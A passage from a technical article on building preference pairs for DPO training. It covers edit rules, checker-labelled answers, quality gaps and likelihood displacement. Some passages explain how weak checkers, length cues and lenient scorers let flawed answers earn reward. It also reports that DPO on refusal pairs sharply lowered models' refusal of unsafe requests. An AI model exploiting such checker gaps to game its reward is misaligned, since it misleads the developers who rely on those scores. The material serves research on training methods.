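*EPPC-OASIS* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) used edit rules to build pairs from messages between patients and clinics. The model's task is to list the kinds of communication in each passage, giving a category, a subcategory and a short supporting quotation for each. The 607 training passages already had lists made by people, with about six entries each, and these became the chosen answers. A script made the rejected answers by damaging a copy of each list in one of three ways, with equal probability.

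| Rule | What the script does | Length of the damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes an entry | Shorter |
| Substitution | Swaps in a wrong subcategory from the same category | About the same |
| Span shift | Cuts or extends the quotation | Shorter or longer |

The pairs made almost no difference. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT reached an F1 score of 60.4 for complete entries and DPO reached 60.8, but the SFT score varied by about a point between random seeds. F1 combines the share of listed entries that are correct with the share of correct entries that the model found.

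One possible reason is that the rules missed common mistakes. After SFT, 59% of test passages had a superfluous entry and 47% had an error in the main category. None of the three rules adds an entry, and substitution never changes the main category.

The scoring may also have hidden some of what the model learned. Quotations average four words, and the scorer accepts a quotation if the words it shares with the reference make up at least 60% of all the words in the two, counting shared words once. Cutting one word from a four-word quotation leaves an overlap of 75%, and adding one leaves 80%. A one-word shift therefore produces a rejected answer that the scorer would count as correct.

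### How a rule can reward length

Deletion always makes the rejected answer shorter. Suppose substitution leaves the length unchanged and span shifts shorten and lengthen quotations equally often (Fodeh and colleagues don't report how often each happens). Someone who picks the longer answer, and guesses when the lengths are equal, would perform as follows.

| Rule | Share of pairs | Chance of picking the chosen answer | Contribution |
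|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | ⅓ | 1 | 0.33 |
| Substitution | ⅓ | ½ | 0.17 |
| Span shift | ⅓ | ½ | 0.17 |

The total is two in three, and you can reach it without reading either answer. The earlier formula for two models that write separately doesn't apply to edited copies.

The average understates the problem because a deletion removes a whole entry, while a span shift usually moves only a few words. When two answers differ in length by more than a few words, the longer one is always the chosen one. A model could learn to list more entries as a result, which would be harmful if it already lists too many. Adding an insertion rule, which puts a false entry into the list, would fix this. With four equally common rules, the longer answer would be the chosen one half the time, and when the lengths differ greatly, the chosen answer would sometimes be the longer one and sometimes the shorter.

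*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* therefore controls the mix of errors. Its models read two accounts of the same event and list the statements that agree, those that conflict, and those that appear in only one account. The table gives the target mix for the rejected lists, and its last column applies the same calculation to the number of items in each list.

| Task | Replacement | Omission | False addition | Longer list is the chosen one |
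|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing statements | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Conflicting statements | 45% | 15% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Statements in one account only | 55% | 30% | 15% | 57.5% |

Replacements weaken the cue, but it disappears only for agreeing statements, where omissions and additions are equally common. For conflicts, the shorter list is chosen 62.5% of the time, only slightly less than the two in three above.

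Still, the uneven mix for conflicts matches a real weakness in Qwen-3-8B. When prompted without further training, the model found 40% of the true conflicts, but only 13% of the conflicts it listed were real. A developer may therefore have to choose between imitating a model's typical errors and balancing the lengths.

The pipeline also limits how much the lengths can differ. An omission or false addition may change the list by at most a quarter of its items, or by one item if the list is very short. For a typical list of 20 statements found in only one account, the limit is five. A typical list of conflicts has only two items, so adding one makes it 50% longer. When the pipeline has to invent an error, it takes the wrong items from the same two accounts, because an item from an unrelated story would be much easier to spot. For example, it might present two agreeing statements as a conflict.

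### Planted bugs and broken limits

Program code suits edit rules because a tiny change can break it. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset of this kind that they used to train a reward model. Its creators introduced bugs into programs and paired each broken version with a correct one. The dataset has 54,000 rows, according to mayankagarwal's *RLHF + Code*, a list of datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

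Suppose a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and a planted bug makes it stop at n − 1. If the broken version also contains a comment such as "bug: misses the last number", a reward model can reject it based on the comment alone. Such comments were removed from Code-Preference-Pairs.

Some changes meant to introduce a bug don't break anything. In a program that finds the largest number in a list, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" gives the same result. To catch most of these cases, the developer runs both versions on a set of tests and keeps the pair only if the original passes and the altered version fails.

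A script can also make a rejected answer by breaking a limit stated in the prompt. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of staling in at most 20 words, and the chosen answer is the 16-word one about starch from the previous section. Adding "This happens to most loaves within a few days" brings it to 25 words, so the longer version becomes the rejected answer. The label is certain, but if every prompt sets a maximum, the shorter answer is always the chosen one and the model may just learn to be brief. To prevent this, the script can reuse both answers with the labels swapped, as in Wang and colleagues' reverse pairs, under a prompt that asks for at least 20 words.

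### Letting a checker set the label

The developer runs the checker on several sampled answers to each prompt. What it tests depends on the task.

| Task | What the checker does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compares the final answer with a known one | Faulty steps |
| Code | Runs the program on a set of tests | Bugs that no test triggers |
| Explicit instructions | Counts words or looks for required items | Whether the text makes sense |

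Checkers can also reject correct answers. A simple text comparison might mark "0.5" wrong when the stored answer is "1/2". Tests can be too easy to catch wrong programs. A program that returns the last number in a list will pass a test for finding the largest number if every test list is in ascending order.

If every sampled answer passes, or every one fails, the prompt yields no pair. For a model that passes with probability p, the chance that N samples include both a pass and a fail is

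1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five samples per prompt, the chance of getting at least one pass and one fail is 94% if the model passes half the time, 41% if it passes 90% of the time and 5% if it passes 99% of the time. As a model improves beyond a 50% pass rate, the same prompts therefore produce fewer pairs.

*Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this loss in practice. Its model takes phone screenshots from before and after an AI agent's action, explains what happened and gives a verdict on whether the action helped. Guo and colleagues sampled five responses for each of 880 actions and compared the verdicts with labels that people had checked. They allowed up to two pairs per action but got only 559 pairs, so at least 321 actions yielded none. Some of these losses came from disputed labels and badly formatted responses.

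### What a right answer leaves unchecked

A solution can reach the right answer by faulty steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in school and competition mathematics. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems with worked solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them. The fine-tuned models then wrote their own solutions, and a script checked only the final answers.

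In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much, so she needs another $5. One solution that passed the check contained the garbled equation 15 × 2 = 30 × 30.

Training on the models' own correct solutions worked as well as training on twice as much data from the larger models. But when Setlur and colleagues kept adding solutions to the same problems, the gains levelled off, and on GSM8K the results got worse. They blamed faulty steps that the checker had let through. To test this, they inserted misleading steps into solutions that still reached the right answer. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals.

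Adding incorrect solutions in the usual way didn't help. DPO on pairs of complete correct and incorrect solutions did no better than SFT. An incorrect solution may contain several good steps before the bad one, and the label counts against all of them. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for the step at which each solution went wrong:

1. They sampled eight incorrect solutions to each problem.
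2. After each step, they had the model finish the solution several times and estimated the chance that at least one of five attempts would be right.
3. They found the first step after which this chance was lowest, and cut the solution off there.
4. They paired the shortened solution, as the rejected answer, with a correct one.

Suppose an incorrect solution to the wallet problem forgets the parents' $15, and the estimates come out like this.

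| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Betty has $50 | 0.9 | – |
| Her grandparents give her $30 | 0.9 | 0 |
| She now has $80 | 0 | −0.9 |
| She needs another $20 | 0 | 0 |

The solution fails at the third step, so the rejected answer ends there. The last step is also wrong, but only because of the earlier mistake. Using five attempts makes the test lenient. If a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. The method therefore mostly selects steps from which the model rarely recovers.

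The change in the last column is known in reinforcement learning as the advantage of a step. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO can have the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by e^(advantage/β). The proof requires the two answers in a pair to share their opening steps and differ in the next one, with the better step drawn according to its advantage. Their main experiments only approximate this, because each pair contrasts a complete correct solution with a shortened incorrect one. The chosen answer will usually be longer, so these pairs contain a length cue much like the one deletion creates.

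DPO on the shortened solutions matched SFT on eight times as much synthetic data. However, the error rate fell slowly as data increased, roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the amount of data. At those rates, eight times the data removes only about 27% of errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also needs many more samples. If each of the eight incorrect solutions has five steps and the model tries to finish the solution five times after each step, every problem needs 200 attempts.

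Pairs of complete solutions can still work. Lee and colleagues' reasoning model, described earlier, improved after training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Setlur and colleagues used older models and took the incorrect solutions from the model being trained, so their result may not hold for newer models or for solutions from other sources.

Faulty reasoning is a risk outside mathematics too. Guo and colleagues labelled their pairs by the final verdict alone and note that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Chen and colleagues measured this problem in a reward model that writes a list of criteria, compares two answers on each criterion, and picks the better answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final choice raised the accuracy of that choice from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the model's verdicts on individual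 criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. When training also guided the choice of criteria and rewarded the individual verdicts, the two figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8%. Another language model did the scoring, using people's written feedback as the reference.

### Do the pairs add anything to reinforcement learning?

A developer with a checker can also use its result directly as a reward. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Pairs built from the same checker contain no extra information about which answers are right. They can still be useful because DPO can reuse a fixed set of answers, including answers from other models, while GRPO has to keep generating new ones.

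*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* compares SFT, DPO and GRPO using the same reference lists. In GRPO, the reward for each answer is mainly its F1 score against those lists. These are the F1 scores for Qwen-3-8B.

| Training | Agreeing | Conflicting | First account only | Second account only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best prompt) | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
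| GRPO | 55.6 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| SFT | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

DPO came last on every task and lowered the score for conflicts, as it did for three of the four models tested. The paper suggests that two lists differing in only a few items give a weak signal about which items to fix. The source of the answers may also matter, since GRPO learned from Qwen's own mistakes, while DPO's rejected lists came from a smaller Llama model or from artificial changes. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs, compared with 33 hours on one GPU for DPO and 11 for SFT. For this task, a developer who has the reference lists is better off training the model to imitate them.

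That experiment compares pairs with reinforcement learning but doesn't combine them. Guo and colleagues applied both to Q-Reflector, in each order. The table gives accuracy on 1,082 new actions. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Training | Overall | Helpful actions accepted | Unhelpful actions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 80.9% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
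| SFT, then imitation of GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 69.2% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Both, then DPO, then GRPO | 80.4% | 75.0% | 87.4% | 81.2% |
| Both, then GRPO, then DPO | 82.2% | 86.8% | 76.1% | 81.5% |

Running GRPO first gave the best overall accuracy, but the averages in the last column are almost the same for both orders. Even the best version was only about 0.3 points above plain SFT on that average. The order mainly changed how readily the model accepted an action. Guo and colleagues don't report a model trained with GRPO alone, so the results don't show whether the 559 pairs added anything. A fair test would compare GRPO followed by DPO with GRPO alone, using the same amount of computation.

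### Where rules stop working

The instructions for Chen and colleagues' reward model separate "hard rules" from "principles". Hard rules cover things anyone can verify, such as format, length, and required or forbidden content. Principles cover qualities such as clarity, depth, and helpfulness.

For the bread question, a script can check that an answer has fewer than 20 words and mentions starch, but not whether a ten-year-old would understand it or whether its tone suits a customer who has just complained about a stale loaf. A developer could have the script count a proxy instead, such as short words for clarity or exclamation marks for friendliness. DPO would then train the model to produce more of whatever the script counts, as it did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

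Even an exact rule covers only one part of an answer. If a wrong answer meets the word limit and the best explanation in the sample exceeds it by a word, labelling by the limit alone would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues instruct the reward model to apply the hard rules first, then use the principles to decide between answers that are still tied. A developer can build pairs in the same way, by using a checker to remove answers that break a firm requirement and a judge to rank the rest.

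## How good must the chosen answer be, and how much worse the rejected one?

Researchers disagree about how much the quality of each answer matters. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer largely decides how well DPO works and that the rejected answer matters much less. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn from the gap in quality between the two answers, provided the chosen answer is about as good as what the model being trained already writes. Both teams trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the disagreement can't come from training different models. It affects cost, because developers should pay for a strong model or for many samples per prompt if the chosen answer matters most, whereas two small models may be enough if the gap does.

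The DPO formula depends on the ratio w/l, so doubling an answer's share of the chosen data has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected data. Pan and colleagues' argument depends on which answers the two sources tend to write. Suppose one chosen answer in a thousand recommends keeping bread in the fridge. The ratio for that answer is 0.005 if 20% of rejected answers recommend it, and 0.0017 if 60% do. At β = 1 the trained model will hardly ever recommend the fridge in either case, so making the rejected answers worse makes little difference. The argument fails if the rejected source often writes good answers, because the result then depends heavily on how often it does.

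### Raising the quality of the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them using scores from a Skywork reward model. They then built two series of datasets. In the first, they always used the worst answer as the rejected one and made the chosen answer better from one dataset to the next. In the second, they always used the best answer as the chosen one and made the rejected answer better. TruthfulQA, in the last column, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

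| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
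| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 58.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answer added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved the score by 2.9. The gap was much smaller on the other benchmarks. GSM8K scores varied by 1.8 points whichever answer was changed, and IFEval scores varied by 1.6 points in one case and 1.4 in the other.

The first series also has a flaw. The rejected answer stays the same, so improving the chosen answer also widens the gap. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets that separate the quality of the chosen answer from the size of the gap. The scores and gaps below come from the same reward model, and each row compares two datasets.

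| What changes | Score of the chosen answer | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, wide gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Chosen answer, narrow gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Gap only | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Gap only | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Raising the quality of the chosen answer by one point added between two and four points on AlpacaEval 2, while widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers by one point added less than one. But even the narrowest average gap was 1.34, which gives the chosen answer a 79% chance of being better under the Bradley-Terry model. The experiment therefore compares clear gaps with very clear ones, and provides little evidence about answers that are almost equally good.

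Imitating the best answers seems to account for most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Further SFT on those answers alone reached 35.8, almost as high as DPO's 36.5. The contrast with worse answers seems to account for more of the improvement on other benchmarks. On IFEval, SFT scored 74.1, no better than the untrained student, while DPO reached 77.4. SFT also trailed DPO by five points on TruthfulQA.

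Pan and colleagues also prove that one version of DPO is nearly the same thing as SFT. In this version the chosen answers stay fixed, while the rejected answers always come from the current model. If β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the average push from the rejected answers is proportional to

Σ π(y) × ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ means the change produced by a small adjustment to the model. The sum is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Pushing down answers in proportion to how often the model writes them therefore has no effect on average. This leaves the push towards the chosen answers and a weak pull back to the reference model. In tests on the UltraFeedback prompts, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 35.8 for SFT. The cancellation doesn't happen when a weaker model writes the rejected answers, which is the case Geng and colleagues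 studied.

### Twenty-one pairs of models

Geng and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected answers together. They paired the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways, with the larger model always writing the chosen answer. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between two models was the difference between their average scores.

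The student's average score over eleven benchmarks rose with the gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data, made with many models and a judge, followed the same curve. Its chosen answers averaged 4.44, compared with 3.98 for those of Qwen 2.5 3B, yet models trained on the two datasets were about equally good.

To measure the effect of answer quality, the team grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen answers and took the best result from each group. Once that model was about as strong as the student, using a stronger one added little to DPO's results. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it kept improving as that model got stronger. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model still beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter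 one. The student had already been through SFT on strong answers, so it may have had less to gain from imitation.

Two results didn't fit the curve. Training the student to prefer the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the 0.5-billion one's helped less than expected from the gap in quality, probably because the chosen answers were so much worse than the student's own. Training it to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion one made it worse than before training. In both runs with the 72-billion-parameter model, the chosen and rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so good that training the student to avoid them suppressed useful behaviour.

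An earlier experiment shows how weak the chosen answers can be. The team removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. So a model can learn from answers worse than its own, although the gain here was small.

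### When all the answers are good

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute updated its preference data by replacing the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. The new data gave no better results than the old. The developers suspected that most of the new models were too good, so that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in quality.

To lower the quality of the rejected answers, they included some answers from weaker models in every set and always rejected the lowest-scoring one. They also tried pairs ordered by model size alone, with Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B. The table gives results for an early 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on nine benchmarks. The average excluding AlpacaEval 2 was calculated separately.

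| Preference data | Average of all nine | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| Old data, from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| New models and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| With weaker models added | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| With the worst answer rejected as well | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Ordered by model size | 57.6 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Size-ordered and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

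The new models raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points, but the average score on the other eight benchmarks fell by 1.7 points, which cancelled the gain. Making the rejected answers worse left the AlpacaEval 2 score about the same and raised the average on the other eight by 2.3 points.

Combining judged and size-ordered pairs worked best, and the developers conclude that the two sources complement each other. But about two-thirds of the advantage over size-ordered pairs alone comes from one benchmark, Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Most of the other scores moved by less than two points.

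The reasoning version of Olmo 3 also learned from contrast. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, so the developers paired the same reasoning with much poorer attempts by Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO on those pairs helped. But a wide gap isn't always enough. Curci and colleagues used the same two models, without their reasoning, for one of their fixed pairs. On average, the resulting data lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by 0.14 points, while judged data raised it by 4.80.

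### How bad should the rejected answer be?

Too wide a gap between the chosen and rejected answers can make the trained model worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the best and worst answers sampled from the model being trained, so drawing more samples widened the gap. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2 with five samples per prompt to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

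To find out why, the team calculated the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores for each prompt, and picked answers at fixed distances from the mean. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8 before training, with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two deviations above the mean | 28.4 | – |
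| One deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Two deviations below | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |

Models learned little when the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one. Results were high and fairly flat when the rejected answer scored between the mean and two standard deviations below it, but fell by seven to eleven points when it was the lowest-scoring answer of all. In tests with 200 samples, a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean also worked best for most of the four models.

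Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on outliers. Best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss they recorded, so the model easily told the answers apart. Their mathematical explanation is less convincing, because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the language model's own probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 answers is often abnormal, for example because it breaks off or switches language. The model soon learns to rank such an answer below a good one, DPO's weight on the pair shrinks, and the model learns little about its common mistakes.

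They propose taking the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random ones as the rejected answer. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, it will average only about 1.2 below, but judging by the table, the difference hardly matters. Results mostly improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, but the extra sampling takes a lot of compute for a small gain. The best answer of 400, paired with one two standard deviations below the mean, scored 49.1, while an earlier team had reported 48.2 for DPO on the same model with five samples.

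Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the smallest gaps, but they measure a different gap. They used DPO's implicit reward to calculate how strongly a model already trained with DPO preferred the chosen answer to the rejected one. They then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. This did better than training on all the pairs in over two-thirds of their tests across four datasets.

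Their reasoning follows from DPO's weights, which shrink as the chosen answer's lead grows, so a model learns more from pairs it has trouble ordering. These pairs can still have a wide quality gap. For example, a fluent answer that recommends the fridge is much worse than the correct one, but a model may barely distinguish the two. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the pairs with the lowest training loss weren't the best. However, Qi and colleagues rank pairs from the most negative lead upwards, so they first pick pairs that the trained model orders opposite to their labels, and some of those will be mislabelled.

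It also isn't clear what a quality gap consists of, even in mathematics. Lee and colleagues sampled solutions to 3,500 problems from a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family on four kinds of pair: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. All four improved its score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Even preferring wrong solutions to right ones helped, so something other than correctness must have produced part of the gain. It may be a difference in the solutions' reasoning, or a general effect of DPO on this model.

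### When training makes the chosen answer less likely

The falling probabilities in Geng and colleagues' two failed runs are an example of likelihood displacement. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. The lost probability must go to other answers, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

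This happens because a language model picks a word by scoring how well its internal state lines up with a stored vector for each word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but one is enough to show the effect, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. No's vector minus Never's is then −1 − (−2) = +1, so the state moves towards "Yes". Each word's score changes by its position multiplied by the distance the state has moved.

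| Word | Position | Start | After moving 1 | After moving 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 46% | 86% |
| No | −1 | 85% | 53% | 13% |
| Never | −2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" improve from 17 to 1 to 46 to 1 and then 126 to 1, so the DPO loss falls at every step. Yet the model ends up saying "Yes". (The example keeps the word vectors fixed, whereas real training changes them as well.)

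Displacement can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. The harmful cases mostly involved pairs of answers with similar meanings.

For longer answers, the team derived a measure of similarity that uses the model's internal states. Add up the states at every token of the chosen answer to get H₊, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H₋. The score, which they call CHES, is

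CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

where the dot is the usual product of two vectors, large when they point the same way. A higher score predicts more displacement. If the two sums point in the same direction and are equally large, the score is zero. If H₋ is twice as large, the score is positive, and if it is half as large, the score is negative. Longer answers have larger sums, so pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high.

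To test the measure, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it, took 512 from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. The drop was sharp in the highest groups, while in the lowest the probability rose. Ranking the pairs by edit distance didn't predict displacement.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen answers lost probability on test prompts as well as on the training data, and links this to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a pair also raised the probability of other answers similar in meaning to the chosen one. Training against a rejected answer could likewise make a chosen answer that resembles it less likely.

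In the most worrying result, DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most of a set of unsafe requests and sampled two answers to each request from each model. A judge preferred refusals to answers that complied, but for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on new prompts. Choosing between the two refusals at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices weren't the cause.

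These were ordinary judge-ranked pairs, made the way most recipes recommend. The pairs with the highest length-corrected scores tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs prevented the fall and raised refusals above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the problem returned. A developer without these scores could try a cruder filter that keeps only pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies.

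### Changing the loss instead of the data

Refusals also no longer fell when the DPO loss included an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely. They rose less than they did with filtering.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compare several other remedies. Their own method weakens the push against a rejected answer once the model already finds it very unlikely. It multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a gate,

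g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the average probability of the answer's tokens (the geometric mean). The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10 and 0.02 when s is 0.02. The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, a small research model, after training on 5,000 human-labelled pairs.

| Method | Lead of the chosen answer | Chosen answer | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
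| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift (weaker push on all rejected answers) | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO (aims for a fixed lead) | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO (aims for fixed scores) | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, or around 11% less likely per token for an answer of 100 tokens. Plain DPO produced one of the largest leads and some of the worst side effects, so a large lead doesn't prove that training went well. The methods that limit the lead did best, and Cal-DPO came close to gating without using a gate. These results all come from one small model, and an answer's probability isn't the same as its quality. However, Mouiche and Bahi report that gating also improved results in pairwise comparisons of the models' answers.

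### What displacement means for minimal edits

Minimal edits cancel out most unwanted differences between the two answers. The main argument against them is displacement. If an editor changes one word of an answer, the model's internal states for the two versions are nearly the same, so H₋ almost equals H₊ and the CHES score is close to zero. When H₊ and H₋ are equally large but point in different directions, as they will for two separately written answers, the score is always below zero. Edited pairs therefore tend to have higher scores, which mean a greater risk of displacement.

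Razin and colleagues' finding about edit distance doesn't remove the worry, because they tested it on UltraFeedback, where different models wrote the answers separately and few of the pairs can have resembled one-word edits. CLAIR's results, described earlier, are more relevant. Its revisions gave their best result with a loss that always raises the probability of the chosen answer, and on one version of the test, training on them with plain DPO brought almost no improvement.

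The kind of edit probably matters more than its size. In all three models that Razin and colleagues tested, training on "Yes" over "No" moved probability only to other ways of writing "Yes". Changing "warming" to "chilling" also reverses the meaning, so any lost probability should go to words like "heating". An edit that changes only the degree, such as "slowly" to "very slowly", is more like "No" over "Never". Nobody has shown that this analogy from single words holds for full answers. A developer can track the chosen answers' log-probability during training to see whether it falls. A fall matters most when the chosen answers are better than the student's own, because the student should be learning to write them.

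### How far the findings agree

The studies disagree partly because they looked at different ranges of quality gap. In Xiao and colleagues' table, widening the gap first helps a great deal, then makes little difference, and finally does harm. Even Pan and colleagues' narrowest pairs had a clear winner, so they may already fall in the range where widening the gap makes little difference. Geng and colleagues included neighbouring model sizes whose answers were almost equally good on average, so they also saw the large early gains. Nobody can check this explanation directly, because one team measured gaps with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's five-point scale.

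The two studies also measured the gap differently. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank the answers in each pair, whereas Geng and colleagues compared two models' average scores and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. If each model's scores vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.8, the larger model writes the better answer 57% of the time when the averages differ by 0.2, and 69% of the time when they differ by 0.55. Some of the benefit of a wider gap in the 21 pairs may therefore come from more accurate labels.

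The results also depend on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers and may favour the same thorough, tidy style as a reward model does. Correcting for length removes only part of that preference. In Olmo 3, better answer writers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the other scores. Xiao and colleagues found that sampling 200 answers instead of five, which improves the chosen answer, barely changed the GSM8K score (77.3 compared with 76.9). Geng and colleagues averaged scores from eleven benchmarks, most of which check whether answers are correct.

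Two findings conflict even on AlpacaEval 2. Pan and colleagues describe the chosen answer's quality as a ceiling on what the student can learn. But when Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, twice the 17.8 that Qwen 2.5 3B scored itself. Pan and colleagues got a similar score, 36.5, by training a model to prefer the best answers to the worst. Geng and colleagues used six times as many prompts and tuned their training heavily, which may explain the large gain, but their student still clearly exceeded the ceiling that Pan and colleagues describe.

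## Which answers and prompts do the pairs need to cover?

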